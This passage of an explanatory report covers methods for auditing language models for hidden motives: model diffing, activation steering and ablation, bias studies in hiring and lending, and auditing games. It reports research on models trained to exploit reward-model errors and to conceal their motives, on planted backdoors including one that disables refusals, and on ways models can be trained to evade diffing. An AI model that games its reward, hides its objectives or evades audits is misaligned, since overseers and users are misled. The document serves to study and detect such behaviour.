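- **Report what the tool produced.** "Descriptions mentioned sponsorship at 9 of 50 positions" is a finding. "The adviser wanted to please its sponsor" is a hypothesis, and the auditor has to test it by changing the prompt or the activations and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

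## Comparing a customised model with its original

A probe or an NLA shows what one model represents, but the auditor must still judge whether that is unusual. If the bank's fund adviser is a customised version of a public model, the auditor can compare the two. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that third parties adapt open-weight models and share them online, and that people who had no part in the training then build them into products. A bank or agency that buys such a product, or fine-tunes an open-weight model itself, can usually download the original too. The auditor can then ask what the extra training changed, which is a much smaller question than what drives the whole model. Researchers call this kind of comparison *model diffing*.

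The simplest comparison is to run the same test on the original model. In the invented fund example, the adviser recommended issuer A's version of a fund 12 percentage points more often than issuer B's. The auditor can run the same 400 pairs on the original model. If the gap is close to zero, the fine-tuning probably introduced the preference. If it is 11 points, most of the preference was already in the original model.

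That test requires a suspicion about issuer A. Without one, a bank that did its own fine-tuning could search its training examples for anything odd, but some preferences leave no visible sign there. In the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model developed a preference for cats after training only on numbers. Comparing the customised model's internals with the original's can reveal even a preference like that.

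### Activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even when it reads about something else. Their method needs the weights of both models and some ordinary web text, but no training data and no guess about the motive:

1. Run the first five word fragments of 10,000 random web texts through both models and record the activations at the middle layer.
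2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the texts.
3. Translate this average into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever word it has just read.
4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and see which subject it drifts towards.

In symbols, the average difference at position $j$ is

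$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i) \right)$$

where $x_i$ is one of the $N$ texts. Both models read the same texts, so most of what the texts contribute cancels out and a constant lean remains. When the researchers added this difference to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your returns.

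The method was tested on 33 models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad medical, sporting or financial advice, six hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases when it had the activation results and up to five prompts to each model. With 50 prompts and no activation results, it did so in 39%. It identified the preference for cats from the activation results alone.

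However, the broad aim is often just the subject the model was trained on. A bank already knows that its adviser has learned about funds, but it needs to know that the adviser favours issuer A. With the activation results, GPT-5 scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on only 30% of the models, though this was far better than the 1% it reached without them.

The lean towards the training subject seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes. When Minder and colleagues removed the lean, the three models they tested predicted their training documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. Mixing unrelated text into the training weakened the lean considerably, even when that text made up only one part in eleven. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5's average grade never rose above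 2, roughly the grade for naming the subject.

### The dominant direction of a weight change

Comparing the two models' weights doesn't require running any text through them, so it can detect a behaviour that no test prompt triggers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares the weights by keeping only the strongest part of the change between the two models.

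A model stores its weights in tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one of them has only four entries. Subtracting the original from the fine-tuned version gives the change:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

A standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change into independent parts and ranks them by strength:

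$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix of threes turns an input of (1, 1) into (6, 6), six times as large, and ignores an input of (1, −1). The other matrix ignores (1, 1) and turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), only twice as large. The method throws the weaker part away and adds the stronger one to the original weights:

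$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Doing this to every matrix the fine-tuning changed produces a third model, which the auditor can question. According to the forum post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, the strongest part may carry the planted behaviour, while weaker parts carry later training that taught the model to deny it. If so, the third model has the behaviour but has not learned to hide it. The post describes this explanation as unverified.

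The test used AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' set of 56 models with planted behaviours. The researchers gave each reduced model 15 prompts inviting a confession, and GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The full version answered the prompts with generalities about hedging, but the reduced version said it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

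One of the ten guesses was right for 85–98% of the models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour. The rate was only 18–38% for models trained on example conversations, which is closer to how a bank would train an adviser. Every AuditBench model also has exactly one hidden behaviour and learned it through LoRA's small set of added weights. On a model with 52 planted biases, the strongest part alone revealed none, and keeping two or three parts revealed three.

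Petrowitsch and colleagues instead turned the strongest directions into words, using a refined version of the Jacobian lens. They planted backdoors in a small Qwen model. One version mentioned whales in any answer about classical music, and another took a negative view of Elon Musk. In 11 of 12 test cases, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of about 72,500 words. An auditor wouldn't know which of the ten to worry about, but could read them all quickly. Someone who knows which comparison the auditor will run can train a model to evade it, and none of the methods the researchers tested withstood every attempt.

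They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which switched off refusals of harmful requests, words about refusing ranked just as high on the control's list. So a word may be on the list only because the training was about that subject. For example, Issuer A's name could appear because the bank's documents mention A often. To check, the auditor can fine-tune another copy of the original model on the same client questions with balanced answers and see whether the name still appears.

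### Differences in next-word scores

Before a model picks its next word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Fine-tuning can raise a word's score without raising it enough for the model to use the word. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such words by running both models on the first 30 word fragments of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position they list the 100 words whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then count how often each word appears across the lists. The method requires the full scores from both models, but not their activations or weights. A customer of a closed model would have to ask the developer for these scores.

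The hardest case was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been given 52 beliefs about what graders reward and had later been trained to conceal them. One was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. "Chocolate" appeared in the list at 12.5% of positions, in text that had nothing to do with recipes. The most frequent words were related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but the researchers already knew the beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor who didn't know them could treat "chocolate" only as a lead to investigate.

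The choice of text affects the result. The researchers found a belief about colour words in Spanish answers when they used multilingual text, so a bank should include its own fund documents as well as web pages. Kocher and colleagues also compared their method with activation differences on models whose training contained up to two parts unrelated text for each part on the subject. Their method gave a GPT-5 auditor more useful evidence at every mixture.

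An auditor can also exaggerate the differences and let the model write. If $\ell$ is a word's score, the exaggerated score is

$$\ell' = \ell_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha \left( \ell_{\text{tuned}} - \ell_{\text{original}} \right)$$

Suppose the original scores issuer A at 2.0 and issuer B at 2.5, and fine-tuning raises A to 2.3 but leaves B unchanged, so the model still favours B. Amplifying the difference with $\alpha$ = 2 raises A's score to 2.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.9, and the model starts to name A. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplifying score differences worked about as well on AuditBench as keeping the dominant weight direction. It also worked when a model prompted to behave safely replaced the original. However, Kocher and colleagues explain that a word with a very low score needs so much amplification that the text may stop making sense before the word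 appears.

### A panel of reference models

SAE features would make the comparison easier to read, but an auditor has to know that a new feature comes from the fine-tuning. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one way to check this, which is to continue training the original model's SAE in stages, changing the text and the model separately.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a model with several others instead of with its own original. They train one shared dictionary of features on four open-weight models from different developers. To audit a new model, they run a few hundred ordinary documents through all five and work out how best to rebuild the new model's activations from the shared features. Whatever the shared features cannot rebuild is the residual:

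$$r = h - D z$$

Here $h$ is the new model's activation, $z$ lists the strengths of the shared features, and $D$ is the table that converts them into the new model's activations. The auditor can then train a small SAE on the residual to find features that the four reference models don't account for.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual features by how much more active each was in conversations where the objective showed than in ordinary ones, and a feature for the planted objective came first in every case. On the Mistral models, the best matching feature from an ordinary SAE ranked 12th on average, and the best from a dictionary trained on a pair of models ranked 9th.

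They then pushed the models away from the six most relevant features at every step of writing. The share of test answers that expressed the planted objective fell from 100% to zero. Ordinary answers did not express it before or after the change, which is little evidence about side effects. Wu and Che note that the push can make answers generic.

The ranking also depended on having conversations in which the objective was obvious. An auditor who already had transcripts of an adviser praising Lunaria Mousse would hardly need a tool to find the motive, though the tool could help locate it inside the model. The tool has not been tested on the harder case, in which the behaviour never appears in the transcripts.

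### Letting a language model compare the answers

A much cheaper approach is to send the same prompts to both models and have a third model describe how the answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model listed the differences in each pair of answers, software grouped the recurring differences, and a language model summarised each group in a sentence. The rival method was to run the same answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and identify features that were active more often in one model's answers.

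The SAE method and the language model were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts. Both detected that a Qwen model had learned to give risky financial advice, although the difference appeared in only 3.4% of cases. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned version's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 word fragments compared with 496 for the original. It also described differences more usefully. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that one used more tables, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

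This is good evidence that an SAE isn't worth using to read answers. It is weaker evidence against comparing models' internals, because neither method used the audited models' activations or weights. Both missed the motive in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the answers, and Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed it.

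Comparing a customised model with its original is useful even without access to their internals. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that automated auditors who could question both versions did better on subtle changes than auditors who had only one, though they failed to find the intended behaviour of a model with a planted secret. A bank should therefore begin by comparing the two models' answers to its clients' questions. This takes little effort, and an internal method is worth using only if it finds something more.

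### When the original is no help

A comparison cannot detect a motive that both models share. If a ministry fine-tunes a DeepSeek model and compares it with DeepSeek's own release, the comparison will largely miss the Chinese government narratives that NIST found, because they appear in both. The auditor has to test the original separately or compare it with models from other developers. Comparing it with a panel of models has a similar limitation, since a trait that the whole panel shares looks normal. When Wu and Che compared an unmodified Qwen model with four Western ones, its framing of political unrest stood out, but they acknowledge that it might not have stood out against more closely related models.

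An auditor may have no trustworthy original to compare against, because the vendor refuses to say which model it started from or built on a version that someone else had already altered. A related model can be enough if the training was narrow. When Minder and colleagues compared ten fine-tuned models with an ancestor from before the developer's chat training, GPT-5 identified the aim of the fine-tuning about as well as it had with the actual originals. Comparing weights still requires two models with the same internal structure, and comparing scores requires the same vocabulary.

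Broad training is the most serious problem for a bank using this comparison. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and only partial traces of training for a specialised field. An adviser fine-tuned on thousands of varied client conversations, a few of which favour issuer A, is much closer to those cases than to a model fine-tuned only on text about cakes. The auditor can test how small a bias the comparison detects by fine-tuning copies of the original on the bank's own data, with 1%, 5% and 20% of the answers altered to favour an invented issuer. If the comparison finds the invented issuer only at 20%, a clean result for the real adviser is almost no evidence against a bias in a smaller share of its training answers.

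## Confirming that a suspected motive drives decisions

Probes, SAE features, NLA descriptions and comparisons with an original model can suggest that the fund adviser represents issuer A as a sponsor, but they do not show that it would recommend different funds without that representation. Similarly, because names and addresses carry information about ethnicity, a lending model may represent an applicant's ethnicity without ever using it. It may instead rely on something correlated with ethnicity, such as the neighbourhood.

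Models can carry information that they don't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a model in which a probe could read how deeply brackets were nested from the activations. On the harder tasks, the model predicted just as accurately after the researchers removed this information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a setting closer to an audit. They told Gemma-2 9B to judge factual statements wrongly, and studied a probe that reads truth from its activations. They made one list of the SAE features that the probe weighted most and another of the features that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only about 12% of the features were on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing the same number of features that only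 the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

To close the gap, an auditor has to change something and see whether the decision changes.

### Changing the input

The easiest way for an auditor to test a suspected motive is to change the prompt. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on job applications in a Japanese setting and found that they favoured women. Removing the applicant's name removed nearly all of this advantage, while an instruction to ignore gender failed in every model. But removing a name also makes an application look incomplete. As a control, the auditor can replace the name with another from the same group, which should not change the decision.

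Proxies are harder to test this way. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the prompt never mentioned the applicant's race but gave the minority share of the neighbourhood's population as a number, so the models did not have to infer it. A real application may contain only an address. Some variables are both a proxy and a fair reason for refusal. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) gives the example of the debt-to-income ratio, which can be a legitimate sign of credit risk or reflect past inequality. Editing the ratio will change the decision in either case.

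To learn whether a model treats an address as a sign of ethnicity, the auditor has to change the model's representation of ethnicity while keeping the address the same.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to an activation $h$. *Ablation* removes whatever the activation already has along that direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and $h \cdot v$ is the multiply-and-add score that probes use. With the sponsor direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier two-number example, the activation (2, 3) scored 3.6. Ablation gives (2, 3) − 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12), which scores 0.

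Zero is not always a neutral score. In that example, texts without a sponsor averaged −0.2, so ablation makes every text look roughly sponsor-free. In another model both groups might score far above zero, and ablation would then produce an activation unlike any that the model normally computes. A gentler edit moves the score to the midpoint $m$ between the two groups' averages:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v - m)\,v$$

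The midpoint was 2.3, so (2, 3) becomes (1.22, 1.96).

Any large enough change to the activations can alter decisions, so the auditor should compare ablating the direction being tested with subtracting the same amount along a random direction. Ablating the random direction instead would be too weak a control. If an activation has 7,000 numbers, its component along a random direction is typically only about 1% of its length, and removing that does almost nothing.

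A steering direction can have a larger effect than a random direction of the same size without being specific to the suspected motive. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered a Qwen model toward a particular task, with an effect of 0.54 on the paper's scale. A random direction of the same size scored 0.18, but three directions for other tasks scored 0.61 to 0.67. The fund adviser's auditor should therefore also test the directions for issuer B and for well-known companies in general. The same paper also swapped the labels on the answers. The unedited models followed the new labels. The effect of steering should have reversed as well if steering had changed how the models did the task, but it did not. If the adviser answers with a letter, the auditor should swap what the letters mean in half the cases.

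*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows how to combine such controls. Raj steered four small models along directions for seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. He chose the layer and strength using one set of examples, then kept both fixed while measuring the effect on new examples. The real directions shifted the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average. Three kinds of control had almost no effect: random directions of equal size, directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random directions scaled to disturb unrelated answers as much as the real ones did.

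Raj also tested unrelated abilities. Settings chosen to limit losses on three standard tests to three points lowered scores on a fourth test, in mathematics, by about ten points on average, although most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. An auditor should check the abilities the adviser needs in its work, such as comparing fees.

### The hiring study

Karvonen and Marks used an internal edit of this kind on the bias that realistic context had brought out in their hiring tests, in which they changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from IT workers. For example, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from about 2 points to 11 when the prompt described Meta as the employer.

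Meta's description praised varied backgrounds, which could have explained the bias. Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages in tests of three commercial models, and the bias stayed about the same size. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. In one test, changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

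For four open-weight models, the researchers then found directions for race and gender by comparing average activations on a separate set of invented scenarios. They set the scores along both directions to the midpoint at every layer and word fragment. Plain ablation had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint edit usually cut the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5.

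The edit also worked on a proxy for race. When the résumés had no names but listed an alumni group, the models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those of Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this gap, using directions learned from explicit signals of race. College affiliation can signal other things too, but this result is good evidence that it influenced the models largely through their representation of race.

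The cost varied by model. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic setting:

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Interview rate before the edit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias. That is hard to accept for Gemma-3 12B, because its rate rose by 13.5 points, more than the largest average gap between groups in the study. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general. The study also compares edited models only with unedited ones, not with models edited along random directions. The edit's transfer from invented scenarios to real résumés, and from names to colleges, is the main evidence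 that it acted specifically on race and gender.

Newer models may have less bias to remove. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. Of the 13 models released since 2024, four showed no reliable racial gap and nine favoured Black names, by at most 3 points. Two of those nine gaps are no longer reliable after correcting for testing 14 models. The prompts named the employer but didn't describe its culture, so larger gaps might appear in prompts with more context.

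### Follow-ups in lending

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used steering to look for gender bias in credit scoring. They had models estimate the probability that each of 1,000 German loan applicants was a bad risk. For Llama-3.1 8B, changing the stated gender moved the average estimate by only 0.7 points. They then removed the stated gender and steered the model between masculine and feminine, staying within the range of strengths the model shows on ordinary text. This moved the average estimate by about 5 points, in women's favour.

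Cyberey and colleagues checked this finding with prompts that gave applicants strongly masculine or feminine names but did not state a gender. The gap was 4.3 points. Steering had little effect on how much weight the model gave to credit history, savings and other financial details. An auditor should aim for the same kind of evidence, where an internal test predicts a bias and an ordinary prompt then confirms it.

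*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports a more dramatic result that is harder to interpret. The researchers, Bank of England staff writing in a personal capacity, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, identical except that one name was typically Black and the other White. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, so its decisions showed no bias. Its activations did differ between the two groups, and the researchers added multiples of the average difference to the model's middle layers. At 40 times the natural difference, the model refused almost all of 32 applications with White names that it had originally approved. Shifting the activations the other way for refused applications with Black names changed few decisions.

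Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits need to examine internal representations as well as outputs. Their experiment shows that amplifying a direction related to race can change decisions. But the natural difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, while the strongest push was about 40% of that size. Their placebo, which used differences between names of the same race, had much less effect, but those differences were much smaller to begin with, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. The model also answered A for approval and B for refusal, so a push toward the letter B would have looked like discrimination.

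A representation that doesn't affect the model's ordinary decisions is a vulnerability rather than a motivation. It still deserves a bank's attention because later fine-tuning might make the model start using it.

### What the fund result supports

In the invented fund example, the auditor computes an issuer direction by subtracting the adviser's average activations on issuer B's versions from its average on issuer A's. On 400 new pairs, the unedited adviser again favours A by 12 points. Ablating the issuer direction cuts the gap to 2 points, while an equally large change in a random direction only reduces it to 11.

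The remaining gap is uncertain. If the edited adviser recommends only A's version in 48 pairs and only B's in 40, the true gap could be anywhere from about −3 to 7 points. One random direction is too few to compare with the issuer direction. If the auditor tries 19, the issuer direction has a one-in-twenty chance of reducing the gap more than all of them by luck.

Suppose the result holds up. The effect of the issuer's name then passes mostly through this direction, and general disruption doesn't explain the drop. That is less than it may seem, because the auditor built the direction from the names. Ablating it may simply stop the adviser from telling A and B apart, which would remove the gap whatever had caused it. Three rival explanations therefore remain:

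- The adviser favours A because A is famous.
- It associates A with good past returns.
- It treats A as a sponsor.

The auditor can separate these explanations by building a direction for sponsorship from texts that never mention A, and other directions for fame and past returns. If ablating only the sponsorship direction closes most of the gap, that strongly supports the sponsorship explanation. The auditor can also test this explanation by changing the prompt. If it is right, the gap should shrink when the client's file states that A pays no commission.

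The auditor must also check that the edited adviser still works. If it now recommends hardly any funds, that alone would close the gap, whether or not the suspected motive had been driving its recommendations. The edited adviser should recommend about as many funds as before and still prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical funds.

### Tracing the bias to its training data

An auditor who has the bank's fine-tuning data can search it for the source of the bias, much as OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward. In the fund example, the auditor might find 600 training conversations that praise issuer A, remove them, and fine-tune a new copy of the original model on the rest.

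Any change to the data can alter a model slightly, so the control is another copy trained without 600 randomly chosen conversations. Training also varies from run to run, so the auditor should train several copies of each kind. If the gap disappears only in the copies trained without the praise, the praise was probably necessary for the bias. If the gap remains in both kinds, the bias may come from the original model or from examples that never name A.

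Outsiders usually cannot run this test on a developer's original model, because they rarely have its training data and could not afford to repeat the training.

### How false findings arise

Testing many features produces false findings even when every test is an intervention. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that measuring how a feature affects outputs does not correct for having tried thousands of them. If an auditor ablates 200 irrelevant directions, and each randomly shifts the adviser's gap by about 3 points up or down, the direction with the largest reduction will seem to cut the gap by about 8 points. As in the search for SAE features, the auditor should choose directions on half of the cases and test them on the rest.

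Flexible analysis causes the same problem. Karvonen and Marks noticed that models with more SAE features related to race and gender seemed to become more biased in realistic settings, but drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many possible ways to analyse them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on scrambled labels as well as real ones, and reporting the cases where it fails.

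Steering too strongly can also produce misleading results. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that in the open-weight model OLMo, steering along even a random direction at high strength moved one kind of outcome by 7 to 8 points. The auditor should start within the range that the model shows on ordinary text and report the weakest steering that changes decisions. An effect that appears only at 20 times the natural strength is weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

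Ablation can also miss a real cause. If the auditor removes the issuer direction at layer 20, layer 21 may recover the issuer from the name in the prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an ablation after which the removed information remained fully readable from the rest of the activation, and treats the lack of an effect on behaviour as uninterpretable. If an ablation doesn't change behaviour, the auditor should train a new probe to check whether the information is gone.

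The model may also have backup pathways. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that when the parts of a model that normally do a job are removed, other parts that had contributed little can become important, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this apparent repair comes from parts that were already pushing the other way. Suppose one part of the adviser pushes toward A with a strength of 10, and another always pushes back with 40% of that strength, for a net effect of 6. Removing the first part also stops the second from pushing back, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10, and the model seems to have repaired 4. On either account, a small effect from one ablation is weak evidence that the part was unimportant. The auditor can ablate the suspected parts together and compare the effect with that of ablating the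 same number of random parts.

### When a bias is a goal

A bias is a consistent lean in a model's decisions. To say that the adviser has the goal of benefiting issuer A is to claim more, namely that it does whatever it represents as being good for A. The evidence an auditor needs grows with the claim:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The adviser represents A as a sponsor | A probe or feature that still works on fresh cases without telltale words |
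| The adviser has a hidden bias toward A | Matched pairs that favour A, with reasons that seldom mention it |
| Sponsorship drives the bias | An internal edit that beats random and related directions on fresh cases and leaves other abilities intact |
| The adviser has the goal of benefiting A | Behaviour that follows A's interests when the usual way of serving them no longer works |

Moving the coin to the left shows whether the game-playing program that learned to run right was pursuing the coin. The auditor can test the adviser in a similar way, by writing some cases in which A has sold a fund that still carries its name and others in which a fund with an unfamiliar name pays its fees to A. An adviser biased toward the name will keep recommending the fund that carries it, while one that aims to benefit A should switch to the fund that pays A. The auditor should also run the same cases with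 issuer B as the beneficiary, in case the adviser responds to any mention of who earns the fees.

A goal should also show up in other tasks, such as choosing documents for a briefing or summarising complaints about A. If one ablation weakens the favouritism in all of them, it probably has a common cause. The auditor can also adapt the method Højmark and colleagues used for reward-seeking, by training one copy of the adviser on documents implying that its recommendations earn A money and another on documents implying the reverse. If the copies recommended A at different rates, that would suggest that the adviser's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the consequences for A.

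The goal might still come from the role the prompt describes, as Shkolnikov warned about the insider-trading experiments. The auditor should therefore repeat the tests under neutral instructions and in several roles.

A bank can act on a confirmed bias without knowing whether it reflects a goal, but the answer affects which remedy will work. Hiding the issuers' names should end a bias toward a name, but an adviser with the goal of benefiting issuer A could still recognise A's funds from their fees or holdings and keep recommending them.

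## How often audits find a motive that was planted

When an auditor clears a bank's AI fund adviser, the audit alone can't show whether the auditor missed something, because nobody has an independent record of what motivates a real model. Researchers therefore measure the reliability of audits on *model organisms*, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw. In an *auditing game*, auditors who don't know the flaw investigate such a model, and the researchers compare the auditors' answer with the flaw they planted.

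Success rates in these games range from under 3% to nearly 90%. Much of the variation comes from how the researchers planted the flaw, which an auditor of a real model cannot know.

### A blind game with four teams

The best-known game comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with one motive behind dozens of odd habits. It did whatever it had learned would score well with a *reward model*, an AI that grades answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. The training had three parts:

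1. The model learned about the errors from invented documents, which described a fictitious University of Oxford study.
2. It learned to exploit 47 of the 52 errors in its answers.
3. It learned never to admit why it behaved this way, partly because the researchers taught it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The finished model also exploited the five errors it had not been trained to exploit, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The only thing connecting these habits was that reward models supposedly rated them highly, so this is good evidence that the model had learned the general motive as well as the 47 habits.

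Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After exploring the model freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the training data.

The decisive evidence was a small set of training documents about the reward-model errors. A team that found them could read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about them. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the SAE features it activated, and found one that responded most strongly to those documents.

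Anthropic's researchers first thought they had extracted knowledge that the model was concealing. They then found the documents equally well with an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. The SAE did better when they started from the model's chocolate omelette recipe. A search based on the recipe returned only other recipes, but the SAE features active as the model wrote it included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

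Auditors also got hints from talking to the model. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of its answer as the opening of a supposed private note, it sometimes went on to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that a real flaw may not come from a small set of documents. A bank that audits a closed model will usually have the same limited access as the team that failed.

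### Automated auditors on the same model

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same target to an automated auditor, a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single auditor found the hidden motive in 13% of attempts. It often kept pursuing an early idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

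Extra attempts alone could account for a gain of that size. If each attempt has an independent 13% chance, four attempts will include at least one success about 43% of the time:

$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$$

Somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is harder outside a game. The researchers also developed and tested the auditor on the same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

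These auditors depended on the training data even when they used interpretability tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own data, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. To test whether an NLA, which describes activations in sentences, could work without the target's data, the researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text. They gave both to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose as auditor because it had no information about the earlier game.

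Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor using a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found the planted motive 12–15% of the time with no access to the training data. Without the NLA, the rate was under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward-model bias.

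This is real progress on the version of the game that most resembles a bank's situation, though at least 85% of attempts still failed. The figures can't be compared with the earlier 13%, because the auditor, its software and the marking scheme had all changed. The new scheme gave explicit credit for evidence from the model's internals. The NLA may also have inherited some information about the Oxford documents from the target's weights. An auditor of a real model could have the same advantage.

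Auditors that could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than auditors that could search all the training data. The second group seemed to assume that the cause lay in later stages of training, and looked mostly there.

The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive for adding it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result with a Llama model trained to have the same motive. One feature of a public SAE was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all habits from the invented list. The same feature was active on the documents describing those habits.

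That feature normally responds to chemistry and other technical text, so its label might not have led anyone to the motive. The researchers didn't test this with an auditing game. Their model resisted black-box methods better than the original did. Asking the original to continue a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits exposed reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples, but the same method almost never worked on the new model.

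### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

These results all concern one motive. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including self-promotion, agreeing with users who are wrong, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they made four versions of a Llama model by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it.

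Half of the 56 models learned the behaviour from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which it had appeared. The others learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The weaker method of teaching a model to conceal the behaviour trained it on evasive answers, and the stronger method also penalised confessions.

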